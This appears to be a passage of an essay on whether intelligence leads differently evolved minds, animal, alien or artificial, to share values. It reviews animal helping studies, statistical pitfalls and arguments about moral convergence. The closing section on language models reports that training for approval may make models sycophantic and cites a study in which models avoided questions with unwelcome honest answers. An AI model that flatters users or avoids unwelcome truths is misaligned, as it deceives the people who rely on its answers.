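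The evidence across species conflicts. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* defends a strong link between group size and brain size in primates. It argues that two studies that found no link had tested what allows a species to sustain a large brain rather than what makes a large brain worth having.

Causes can also run in other directions. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that, among 1,176 bird species, those that fed their young for longer had larger brains, but the number of carers made no difference. The paper proposes that parents have to supply the energy for a growing brain, in which case care comes before intelligence. Thornton and colleagues note that care by non-mothers goes with larger brains in some groups of mammals, though not in primates. In those groups, cleverer species might be more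 helpful even if care was the only cause of the link. There may be no single first cause, since *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* notes that brain size, shared childcare and cooperation probably reinforced one another.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

The most useful comparison is between clever and less clever species that live in the same way. If the clever ones help more, group life can't be the reason. When the primate study approximated this comparison by analysing brain size and childcare together, brain size had no significant effect. The bird studies couldn't do the same because all their species come from clever families.

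Holding group life constant can also mislead. If intelligence leads animals to form groups, and living in groups makes them helpful, then intelligence causes helping through group life, and comparing only group-living species would hide that effect. The possibility matters because *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* describes research that treats the social environment as both a pressure on animals' decisions and a result of them.

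Chimpanzees and bonobos allow a different comparison, because they live differently but are similarly intelligent. That similarity means comparing them can't show that intelligence has no effect on values.

Clever solitary animals are useful evidence because group life is unlikely to have caused their intelligence. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, predicted that brain size would go with habitat rather than sociality, and their data supported this. They also list vertebrates that don't fit a purely social explanation, such as African mole-rats, whose solitary species have larger brains and more neurons than the social ones. If clever solitary animals were also considerate, that would be good evidence that intelligence was the cause, but octopuses show little sign of being considerate.

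Breeding experiments can provide better evidence still, because the researcher changes the brain without changing the animals' way of life. Researchers have bred guppies for a larger or smaller telencephalon, the front part of the brain, and after five generations the two lines differed by about 10% in its volume. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found no difference in how their shoals moved. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* found that fish with the larger telencephalon made faster group decisions when a predator threatened. Neither experiment measured helping, and a 10% difference between guppies is much smaller than the difference between a guppy and a crow. But a similar experiment on helping would be more informative than many further surveys.

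The choice of species can also create a false pattern. If 100 species were split evenly among the four combinations of clever or not and helpful or not, the two traits would be unrelated. Researchers who studied only species known for at least one trait would leave out the 25 with neither. In their sample, half of the clever species and all of the less clever ones would be helpful, so intelligence would seem to make animals *less* helpful. This error would count unfairly against the shared-morality claim. Burkart and colleagues partly avoided it by including lemurs and squirrel monkeys, which aren't known for either trait.

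### What three birds can show

Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, so neuron counts are a natural alternative. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) estimated how many neurons various birds have in the pallium, including ravens, rooks and jackdaws. Horn and colleagues later gave these three species the group service test.

| Species | Neurons in the pallium | Rank by neurons | Trials in which one bird fed another | Rank by feeding |
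|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | About 1.2 billion | 1 | 21% | 2 |
| Rook | About 0.8 billion | 2 | 2% | 3 |
| Jackdaw | About 0.5 billion | 3 | 33% | 1 |

The species rank differently by neuron count than by food given, and the one with the fewest neurons gave the most. If anything, this counts very slightly against intelligence as the cause. The figure for rooks is especially doubtful because only three of the 12 got used to the device. If a fuller test had put rooks at 25%, the three species would have ranked in the reverse order of their neuron counts, and someone might have taken this as evidence that cleverer crows are more selfish.

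Even a perfect match between the two rankings wouldn't be remarkable. Three species can be ranked in six orders, so if neurons had nothing to do with feeding others, the rankings would still match by chance one time in six and be exactly reversed just as often. A researcher ready to announce either result would then have a one in three chance of announcing something false.

The probability that *n* independent cases match perfectly by chance is 1/*n*!, which is one in 24 for four cases and one in 120 for five. A perfect order of five would be hard to dismiss, but we can count only about five separate origins of intelligence, so nearly every available lineage would have to fit it.

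Testing more birds of the same species doesn't add cases to a comparison between species. The 35 ravens, rooks and jackdaws provide at most three. Burkart and colleagues make the same point about their own experiment, in which groups or even species are the independent data points.

These probabilities also assume that the researcher chose the measures in advance. Suppose the researcher could instead choose among neuron count, brain size, brain size relative to body size, and tool use after seeing the results, and suppose these measures were unrelated. With three species, the chance that at least one measure matched the order of feeding perfectly would be 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%. Real measures of intelligence overlap, so the chance would be lower, though still well above one in six.

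Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, show how much such choices can matter. They analysed brain size several times in up to 59 species of crows and related songbirds, changing the variables and their sources. One measure of how variable a species' surroundings are was linked to brain size, but another was not. In one model, birds that foraged in small groups had larger brains than those that foraged in pairs, as a social explanation might predict. When the researchers added ecological variables, birds that foraged alone also had larger brains than those that foraged in pairs. Hooper and colleagues say they could have drawn several contradictory conclusions from these analyses.

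### One event counted many times

All mammals make milk and have a chain of three small bones in the middle ear, and no other animals have both. Presumably neither trait caused the other, yet a standard test for correlated evolution finds a strong link between them. *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell, 2018) explains why.

Let *t* be the length of the branch of the family tree on which both traits arose, and *T* the combined length of all the branches. If each trait arose once, independently of the other, the chance that both arose on that branch is (*t*/*T*)². If the second trait always comes with the first, the chance is *t*/*T*. The pattern is therefore *T*/*t* times as probable if the traits are linked.

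Suppose the branch lasted 20 million years and all the branches add up to 400 million, for a ratio of 20. Adding more mammals and reptiles until the branches total 800 million years raises the ratio to 40, although each trait has still evolved only once. Uyeda and colleagues don't think the test is wholly unreasonable, because it would be quite a coincidence for two unrelated traits to appear on the same branch and never disappear. But this reasoning assumes that researchers picked the traits without knowing which species had them. In practice, they often pick traits because those traits distinguish a group.

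The marmoset family raises a similar worry, since its members all have small brains, share childcare and readily help others. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two unrelated traits that both changed abruptly on the branch leading to one group of species. Methods that correct for shared ancestry still often produced a significant link between the traits. Burkart and colleagues used a method of this kind. Their data favour childcare over brain size as the explanation for helping by a ratio of roughly 21,000, but that comparison leaves out a third possibility, that a single unusual event in the ancestor of marmosets and tamarins changed several traits together.

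### Updating from even odds

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. By Bayes' theorem, a reader's new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. For example, a reader might start at even odds between "intelligence drives concern for others" and "way of life drives it". If a data set is three times as probable under the second explanation, the odds become 3 to 1 in its favor, and the reader's belief in it rises from 50% to 75%.

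Now suppose there are three such data sets, one each for primates, corvids and parrots. We can multiply their ratios only if the data sets are independent, which would give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and a belief of 27/28, or 96%. *Windfalls and pitfalls*, a paper about the search for disease genes, explains this condition by comparing trials with genetic studies. If three well-run trials on separate patients each have a 5% chance of a false positive, all three will give one only 0.05³ of the time, or once in 8,000. This calculation isn't quite right for genetic studies, because people in separate samples share ancestors.

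The three data sets come from species that share ancestors, and all were collected with the group service test. Two of the researchers who tested the corvids also worked with Brucks and colleagues on the parrots. Any flaw in the test may affect every result.

A simple model shows how much this matters. In this model, if way of life is the driver, every data set will show it. If intelligence is the driver, each data set still has a one-in-six chance of pointing to way of life by bad luck. There is also a 20% chance that the shared method would point to way of life whatever the truth. If all *n* data sets point to way of life, the likelihood ratio for way of life over intelligence is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/6)ⁿ).

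| Data sets | Ratio if treated as independent | Resulting belief | Ratio with a possible shared flaw | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 3 | 27 | 96% | 4.9 | 83% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 5.0 | 83% |

With these numbers the ratio can never exceed 5, however many species take the test, because one flaw could explain all the results at once. A different kind of test would add more. After three data sets, an independent result with a ratio of only 2 would raise belief from 83% to 91%. The vole experiments used a different method. They measured consolation without a food-giving device, and also found a difference that went with breeding system.

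Even odds between two explanations also assume that one of them is the full explanation, but intelligence and way of life might both contribute. Suppose the reader gives 40% to each explanation alone and 20% to a combination of the two. If a data set is three times as probable under either view that includes way of life as under intelligence alone, the probability of way of life alone rises only from 40% to 55%. The combination rises to 27%, and intelligence alone falls to 18%.

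### From animals to minds that can reflect

Suppose that, after allowing for all this, a reader goes from 50% to 80% confident that animals' concern for others depends more on their way of life than on their intelligence. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, which lies between the values for one data set and for two that may share a flaw. The equivalent claim about minds that can reason about and revise their own values is that their concern for others depends more on the conditions that formed them than on how intelligent they are. The animal evidence supports this claim only if such minds resemble animals in the relevant way.

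This calculation assumes a 30% chance that the animal result applies to reflective minds. The reader should be 80% confident if it applies and stay at 50% if it doesn't, so overall confidence about reflective minds should be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%. That is a gain of nine points, compared with 30 for animals.

| Probability that the animal result applies | Belief about reflective minds, if 80% sure about animals | Belief about reflective minds, if certain about animals |
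|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 55% |
| 30% | 59% | 65% |
| 60% | 68% | 80% |

If the probability that the animal result applies to reflective minds is 30%, becoming completely certain about animals would add only six more points, while doubling that probability would add nine. Someone who mainly cares about reflective minds therefore has more to learn from studying how they differ from animals than from more tests on crows.

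The calculation treats the 30% as fixed, which may be wrong. A pattern that held in birds, mammals and octopuses would suggest something general about minds, and would be a reason to raise the figure. Humans also provide some evidence that the animal results are relevant, since we can reflect and the human data fitted the primate pattern. But the humans in that study were children aged about four and a half to seven, who had probably done little to revise their values. Natural selection also shaped every animal in the comparison, and a mind that arose in another way might not follow the same pattern.

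### Errors to look for in someone else's argument

These errors change the answer most. The size of each effect comes from the illustrations above.

| Error | Effect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a common cause | A difference of 36 points in helping where intelligence has no effect | No comparison with less clever species that live the same way |
| Treating animals as a direct guide to all minds | A belief of 80% instead of 59% | A move from "clever animals" to "intelligent minds" with no discount |
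| Leaving out a plausible explanation | A belief of 75% instead of 55% | Evidence against one view presented as proof of its rival |
| Counting related results separately | A belief of 96% instead of 83% | A long list of species or studies with no count of separate origins or methods |
| Choosing the measure after seeing the results | A chance match 52% of the time instead of 17% | Unexplained switches between brain size, neuron count and tool use |

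Circular reasoning is harder to spot because it happens before any calculation. *How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* (Sinnott‐Armstrong et al., 2022) describes researchers who infer a flower's pollinator from its colour and size, then use the inferred pollinator to test whether colour and size go with pollinators. Writers on animal minds make the same mistake when they pick species as examples of cleverness partly because those species are kind. A reader can check for this by asking how the writer measured intelligence, and whether the species would still count as clever if nobody had seen how it treats its companions.

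## Whether reflection would bring differently evolved minds to agree

Studies of animals show which motives evolution tends to produce, but as far as anyone knows, only humans question their own motives. People sometimes change them too, as when they give up meat they enjoy or send money to strangers they will never meet. This is one reason to give the animal findings less weight when considering minds that reflect. Someone who believes that intelligence brings values together could accept that ravens, bonobos and octopuses want different things, but argue that they would agree if they could think it over. No experiment can test this yet, so the debate relies heavily on imaginary creatures, one of the oldest of which is a bee.

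### Darwin's bees and the replies to them

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became roughly as intelligent as a human. He reasoned that some motives outlast others. Swallows sometimes fly south while they still have chicks in the nest, because the urge to migrate is briefly stronger than the urge to feed them. The urge to migrate ends with the journey. Darwin thought a swallow with a human memory would then feel remorse, because she would still care about the chicks and couldn't stop picturing them. He added that language would let the group make its wishes known, and habit would strengthen the tendency to obey them.

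Darwin expected intelligent social animals to have some morality, but he expected their way of life to influence what it demanded. If people grew up in exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees are sisters, and in autumn they drive the males out of the hive to die.

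The writer and campaigner Frances Power Cobbe objected in *Darwinism in Morals*. She believed that the moral law was a necessary truth that bound every rational being, whereas on Darwin's account it could have been the reverse of what it is. She warned that people's acceptance of his account would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". That is a reason to dislike the theory, but not to think it false. Darwin answered in his second edition that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community, so duty in the hive wasn't simply human duty reversed. But almost any two moralities agree if they are described as vaguely as "serve your community", which covers both a bee killing her brother and a woman nursing hers.

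The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin was doubtful, since many human societies had dealt with that question by killing infants. But Sidgwick had noticed a gap in Darwin's example, in which the bees have human intelligence but have apparently never used it to ask whether they need to kill their brothers.

If the workers were a little fond of the males, reflection might lead them to give that fondness more weight. If they had no such feeling, they would need to find a reason that didn't depend on anything they already cared about. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons exist.

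### Evolution as a reason to doubt our own values

In *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* (1985), the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse treated morality as an adaptation that helps social animals cooperate, so beings with a different biology could have a different morality. The next year he and the biologist E. O. Wilson imagined an intelligent species that considered cannibalism and eating one another's faeces highly moral. (Termites eat each other's faeces, which helps them pass on the microbes that digest wood.) Ruse and Wilson concluded that no moral principles exist apart from the nature of particular species. Ruse also argued that people have to feel that morality is objective, because they would too easily break a rule they all saw as a mere preference.

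An imaginary species can show only that a strange morality is possible. The argument is more troubling when applied to our own values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain why with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true (one species of baobab does grow there), but you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Natural selection may have worked like the pill, by giving us whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors reproduce.

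Sharon Street developed this into a dilemma in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). The paper argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, so a realist has to explain how that influence relates to these independent truths about value.

- **If there is no relation**, evolution pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but it would be a remarkable coincidence.
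- **If there is a relation**, the realist has to explain it, presumably by claiming that ancestors who grasped moral truths left more descendants. That is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a simpler rival. Ancestors who felt that they should feed their children had more surviving children because the feeling led them to provide food. This explanation doesn't need moral truths at all.

Street uses real animals to show how different our values might have been. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that circumstances called for killing another male's offspring, and females wouldn't hold it against them.

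We can examine our instincts instead of simply trusting them, but Street argues that we can examine a value only by relying on other values, which evolution also influenced. A reflective lion might notice that killing cubs conflicted with something else he wanted, and give up whichever mattered less to him, but he couldn't set aside everything he wanted and compare it with the truth.

Street concludes that what is valuable for a creature depends on its own attitudes. Dale and Saad compare views of this kind to etiquette, where the facts would have been different if people's attitudes had been. On such a view, lions and people could both reason perfectly and still disagree, though they wouldn't have to. *Science-informed normativity*, a forum post about how values change as our picture of the world does, describes a range of possibilities, from very similar values ending up far apart as small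 differences grow to very different values turning out to concern the same underlying thing. Street's dilemma is about what makes values correct rather than where reflection leads, so it doesn't show which of these is more likely.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution casts doubt on egoism but not on universal benevolence, because selection had an obvious tendency to make us favour ourselves but no obvious tendency to make us favour everyone. If all reflective species rejected the values that evolution explained and kept the rest, they might all become impartial.

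But this test could give different answers in different species. Selection has given worker bees little reason to favour themselves. A bee that could reflect on her values might therefore distrust her devotion to the colony, and conclude that self-interest was one of the few values whose origin gave her no reason for suspicion.

### Whether reason could discover moral truths

Realists think they can escape the dilemma. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Debate* that evolution made us very intelligent and we then worked out the moral truths for ourselves. Selection didn't favour knowing that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but we were clever enough to prove it. If we learn moral truths in the same way, any sufficiently intelligent species should be able to learn them too.

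His evidence is that people hold many moral beliefs with no clear survival value. One is that distant people matter as much as nearby ones. Another is that "better than" is transitive. For example, if a holiday is better than a concert and the concert is better than a nap, the holiday must also be better than the nap. If morality were only an adaptation, he would expect more beliefs like "having many children is obligatory".

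The belief about distant people is the better example, because consistent preferences have a practical use. An animal that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could keep giving something up to swap one for the next, and end up with the one it had at the start. A principle about consistency also doesn't settle which things are better than others. Darwin's bees could accept it and still rank a hive without brothers above a hive with them.

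Joyce argues that the truth of simple arithmetic helps to explain why believing it was useful, whereas believing that one should feed one's children would be useful whether or not it was true. If two lions walked behind a bush, one after the other, an ancestor who thought that one and one made zero might walk over to the bush and be in danger because there really were two lions. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane replies that the danger came from the lions and not from any facts about numbers, so mathematics may be open to doubts similar to those about morality.

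Animals provide a modest test of the comparison. Ditz and Nieder reported in 2015 that crows have neurons tuned to particular numbers of items, much like those in monkeys, although crow and monkey brains have very different structures. Some grasp of number seems to have evolved in both because the world contains countable things. The nearest equivalent for morality would be a concern for others that appeared wherever intelligence did, and the results from ravens, capuchins and marmosets don't show that. The test is only modest because counting food and feeding a companion are very different from proving theorems and doing moral philosophy.

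*Morality isn't objective*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, objects to his reliance on how plausible moral claims seem, because this may just be a matter of how intuitive they are. Intuition is an especially poor guide across species. If a termite philosopher found it obvious that eating faeces was a duty, Bentham's Bulldog would have to say that either he or the termite was mistaken, and explain how either could find out which.

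The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell is a moral realist, but he doubts that intelligence alone would bring minds to agree. He pictures possible beliefs as a giant spider's web with many clusters, each a set of moral views that fit together well. Reasoning makes a mind's views more coherent, and so moves it toward a nearby cluster. Nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the others, so a mind that starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it. We may have started in the right part, but that would be due to our initial values rather than our intelligence. Moral realism could therefore be true even if differently evolved minds never came to agree.

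Even a mind that found the truth might not care about it, as Dung pointed out. Every mathematician on every planet could agree that there are infinitely many primes, and some could still not care. Many realists reply that moral truths are different because they are about what to do, so nobody could fully understand one and remain unmoved.

The evidence from humans isn't encouraging. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed American professors about moral questions. About 60% of those who specialised in ethics rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, which wasn't significantly different from the figure for other professors. Expertise changed their beliefs much more than their diet. A realist can say that the ethicists were weak-willed or hadn't fully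 understood, and a perfectly rational mind might do better.

### The convergent morality thesis

Someone who doesn't believe in independent moral truths can still expect reflective minds to agree. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, suggests that morality would be objective in a useful sense if many civilisations of evolved beings eventually settled on the same norms. He calls those norms an attractor state, the term Kulveit and Hadshar used for the streamlined body of sharks and dolphins.

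Two other forum users deny that this would make morality objective. Robi Rahman thinks it would show only that we and some aliens had the same opinions. Neel Nanda says he wouldn't approve of torturing criminals even if most civilisations did. They may be right about objectivity, but the shared-values claim requires only agreement. Nanda also asks how we know that moral beliefs converge at all rather than going round in cycles, which does bear on that claim.

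Cotton-Barratt had worked the idea out more carefully in March 2024 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. His *convergent morality thesis* is that some "non-tiny fraction" of possible minds, including ours, would want approximately the same things if they knew more and thought for longer. He suspected that these minds may share something quite simple, perhaps that they evolved in a social setting and are good at moral reflection. He was about 75% confident in the thesis, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, and warned that the figure wasn't robust.

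His main evidence comes from people. Reflection often leads us to moral views that we could have defended to our former selves. We also tend to move toward the opinions of thoughtful people who have spent a long time on a question. If he had to hand someone control of the universe, he would care mostly about whether they would try hard to work out what was right, and less about their current beliefs. He notes that these intuitions are stronger for people from similar cultures.

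He then considers three possible outcomes of human reflection. He gives a 40% chance that people would end up with significantly different values from one another, 15% that humans would agree among themselves but not with aliens, and 45% that humans would agree with at least some aliens. The 45% seems low for someone who is 75% confident in the thesis. But he argues that the outcome where people disagree with one another should count for much less in practical decisions. Without it, agreement with at least some aliens has 45 of the remaining 60 points, which happens to be 75%.

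The most doubtful number is the 15%. Cotton-Barratt lowers the probability of this possibility because it is more complicated, requiring human minds to be unusually close to one another compared with other minds. But such closeness is normal in biology. Humans resemble one another more than they resemble octopuses because they share a much more recent common ancestor. If the second possibility deserved 35% and the third 25%, the same calculation would give 25/60, or about 42%. A companion post, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, also acknowledges a risk that evolved social aliens wouldn't converge on our morality.

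A narrow set of values isn't necessarily hard to reach. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about how good the future might be, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers were aiming at flight. Similarly, many minds might find the same narrow set of values if they were all looking for it. But an engineer anywhere can tell whether an aircraft flies, and it isn't clear that a reflective lion and a reflective human would share any test of success.

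Cotton-Barratt also describes a more convoluted route to agreement. Civilisations that could never communicate might each work out what the others would accept, and all act on the terms of a grand bargain. One reader objected that this would be a compromise between minds that *hadn't* converged. Cotton-Barratt replied that knowing about such a bargain might influence how minds reflected, so compromise and convergence may not be clearly distinct. They differ at least in principle, because a mind that keeps to a bargain for what it gets in return would still have its old final goals.

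### Rules that most societies need

Minds with different goals can agree on rules. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, the members of one society value paperclips above everything, and the members of another value staples above everything. Both societies would probably forbid theft, because theft would make it harder to produce what they wanted.

A game shows why the ban doesn't depend on the goal. Two paperclip makers each care about their own pile, and each day either can steal from the other. If neither steals, each makes 3 paperclips. If both steal, each makes 1. If only one steals, the thief gets 5 and the victim gets none. After any theft they stop trusting each other, and both steal every day from then on. Let *d* be the chance that they meet again after each day. Honesty yields an expected total of 3/(1 − *d*) paperclips, and stealing at once yields 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty does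 at least as well when *d* is 1/2 or more, and this remains true if the payoffs are in staples or grandchildren.

The result depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. If the victim can only carry on as before, the thief gets 5 every day instead of 3 and never does better by being honest. David Hume made a similar point in 1751 about imaginary rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak to resist. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that they would have no claim on us in justice. A rule that arises because everyone gains from it may not protect those whose cooperation nobody needs.

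The rules a society needs also depend on its members' bodies. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that any human society needs some limits on violence, because people are easy to hurt. He noted that shells make some animals almost immune to attack by their own kind. If people were like that, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. The table extends his reasoning to other rules.

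| Rule | Why a society might need it | Who might not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't kill other members | Members are easy to kill | Animals with shells that others can't break |
| Don't take what others have stored | Goods are scarce and members have separate interests | Members who care only about the group's total |
| Keep promises | Exchanges take time | Animals that never meet twice |
| Look after the young | The young are helpless | Octopuses, whose hatchlings fend for themselves |

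Most intelligent social species would probably face the first three problems, so they seem likely to agree on many rules. This agreement would be instrumental and wouldn't make the paperclip makers care about staples. The two societies might even go to war over wire, which both need.

### Whether colony life could produce morality

If every member of the first society wanted as many paperclips as possible and didn't mind who made them, one member would have no reason to resent another for taking her wire. She might think he would waste it, but they would only be disagreeing about how to make paperclips. A bee colony is closer to this society than a chimpanzee troop is, so it is unclear whether Darwin's moral bees could have evolved.

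In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Rachell Powell argues that minds evolved separately in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods, the group that includes insects. "Mind" here means roughly the ability to perceive a world of objects and act flexibly in it. Powell has since examined whether insect societies have anything like social norms, meaning shared standards that members apply to themselves and one another.

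Insects do have enforcement. Worker honeybees can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs and leave the queen's alone. Francis Ratnieks explained this in 1988 by comparing how closely a worker is related to the queen's sons and to other workers' sons. Her relatedness to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, is 0.25. If the queen has mated equally with *n* males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*. This is below 0.25 whenever *n* is more than 2, and honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. Workers therefore pass on more of their genes by raising the queen's sons.

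Paper wasps enforce something closer to honesty. Their facial markings signal how well they fight, and when Tibbetts and Dale (2004) painted weak wasps to look strong, rivals attacked them more.

A worker honeybee can eat another worker's egg because it smells different from the queen's, without thinking that the other worker has done wrong. Norms would need something more, such as a standard that members could learn, dispute and apply to themselves. Animals have most use for norms when their interests partly overlap, because there is no cooperation to regulate when interests are completely opposed and little to regulate when they are identical. Honeybees still have some conflicts, but selection has settled many of them through chemistry and workers' limited ability to reproduce.

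Colony life may not favour large brains either. The naked mole-rat, which has few neurons, lives more like a bee than any other mammal does, with one breeding queen and many workers. Its solitary relatives have larger brains. This is weak evidence from one family of rodents, but it suggests an animal may be unlikely to evolve both the intelligence of a human and the colony life of a bee.

If so, reflective species would be more alike than Darwin's example implies, because nearly all of them would come from societies whose members have their own interests. This supports the convergent morality thesis a little, but lions, chimpanzees and meerkats all live in such societies, and infanticide occurs in all three species. A dominant female meerkat who kills her helpers' pups behaves somewhat like the mothers in Darwin's example, even though meerkats don't live in hives.

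### Forecasts about aliens

Writers who predict what intelligent aliens would be like disagree less than they seem to. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection should operate wherever there is complex life, so aliens would face many of the problems animals face on Earth. He expects aliens with advanced technology to be social, because technology depends on individuals cooperating and learning from one another. His forecast is mainly about how aliens live, and it leaves open how they would treat anyone outside their own society.

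Nate Soares wrote about aliens in 2022, giving numbers he called rough and off-the-cuff. He thought it entirely possible that they would have almost nothing in common with us, though he also found a lot of overlap plausible. He tentatively guessed that many would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly. The grudging traders behave like the paperclip makers in the game, who are honest only with those who can retaliate.

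Soares thinks that broad concern for others depends on three things in a species' past. Its members needed help from more than their relatives to succeed. They couldn't calculate exactly which acts of kindness would benefit them, so they were kind more often than was useful. And they became intelligent too quickly for selection to remove the extra kindness.

The way humpback whales respond to killer whales fits the second condition. Pitman and colleagues (2017) collected reports of 115 encounters between the two species. Humpbacks often approached and harassed killer whales that were hunting, and in most cases where observers could identify the prey, it was another species, such as a seal. A likely explanation is that humpbacks evolved a simple habit of approaching killer whales that attack, which protects their own calves and sometimes saves a seal as well. The habit might also discourage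 killer whales from hunting nearby.

Kershenbaum thinks nearly all technological aliens are social, while Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. Both could be right, because a species can be social without being kind to strangers. The animal evidence is compatible with both forecasts.

Even if these writers agreed, they wouldn't provide three independent pieces of evidence, because they are all reasoning from life on one planet. Soares also points out that shared concerns can do harm, since an alien that cares about suffering is more likely than an indifferent one to cause it deliberately as well as to prevent it.

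### What human moral history can show

Humans are the only species whose reflection we can study, and many people see moral progress in our history. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out the argument that growing agreement about slavery and the treatment of animals is evidence that people are discovering objective moral truths. The philosopher Michael Smith adds workers' rights, women's rights and democracy to these examples.

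Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered the behaviour good. The exception was in Chuuk, in Micronesia, where some people admired open theft as a show of dominance. The paperclip and staple societies would also need rules for most of the seven kinds of cooperation.

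People agree much less about ends. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, and roughly a third favoured each of the three main theories of ethics. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts against moral realism, expects reflection to bring some agreement but thinks people often overstate how much. He is especially doubtful about population ethics, which includes the question whether adding happy people makes the world better. Any civilisation that could settle other planets would face that question, and careful people have reached opposite answers.

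Historical agreement may also have other causes. In the 1880s Francis Galton objected to an early comparison of marriage customs across cultures because the societies might have copied one another. The abolition of slavery spread partly by copying and partly by force, since Britain used its navy and treaties to press other countries to end the slave trade. So of the dozens of countries that abolished slavery, only a few may have changed their minds independently.

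The movement has not always been in one direction, either. Slavery had largely died out in north-western Europe by the late Middle Ages, but European powers later built an enormous slave trade across the Atlantic. This looks more like Nanda's cycles than steady convergence, though the later abolition was much more widespread than the earlier decline.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Powell argue that humans inherited a flexible moral capacity, which tends to make people hostile to outsiders when disease, conflict or scarcity threatens them and can make them more inclusive when life is safe. If they are right, some of what looks like the result of reflection is a response to better conditions, and a species without this flexibility might not respond the same way.

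But the more basic limit is that humans are one lineage. Confucius and the rabbi Hillel, probably independently, both taught versions of the rule that you shouldn't do to others what you wouldn't want done to you. They count as two cases of separate human cultures reaching the same idea, but as only one case when the question is whether separately evolved minds can.

Human history shows that reflection can take a species a long way from what natural selection favoured. People use contraception, take vows of celibacy and campaign for the welfare of chickens. When they argue for such changes, though, they usually appeal to something their listeners already feel. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion for British abolitionists that showed a man in chains, with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The appeal relied on people's sense that they owed something to their brothers.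 It would not have worked in Darwin's hive, whose members would think it right to kill their brothers.

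## What carries over to AI systems

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no relatives, but they learned from an enormous amount of text by people who do. Developers build them in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in billions of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant, often by asking people to rate its answers and reinforcing the ones they like. Neither stage is much like how crows or apes evolved, so the animal findings apply to a language model only if the conditions behind those findings still hold.

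If values are systematic preferences, a model that reliably picks one kind of option over another has values, even if it has no feelings. We can therefore ask whether intelligence brings values together in models too.

### Four conditions behind the animal findings

Every animal discussed so far descends from ancestors that survived and reproduced, which is enough to explain why limpets and chimpanzees both guard their food. Heylighen points out that language models have no such history. Developers and customers keep useful models, and a model that loses power stops without trying to restore it. He infers that models have no urge to dominate, because that urge comes from competing for resources. He expects selection for usefulness to produce sycophancy instead, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

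This seems right about where the urge comes from in animals. But the people who wrote the training text did descend from survivors, and they wrote a lot about power, fear and death. A model that learns to continue their text could acquire some of their motives.

Dependence on companions carries over in an altered form, since a model has no group-mates to feed or groom but depends on human approval during training. We might therefore expect it to help people unless helping would displease them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in 20 models that had to choose which of two questions to answer. The models favoured questions where a good answer could help a lot. They avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome, and would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

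This dependence mostly ends with training, but the tendency to help can continue afterward. Evolved motives also outlast their original purpose, as humpback whales that protect seals suggest.

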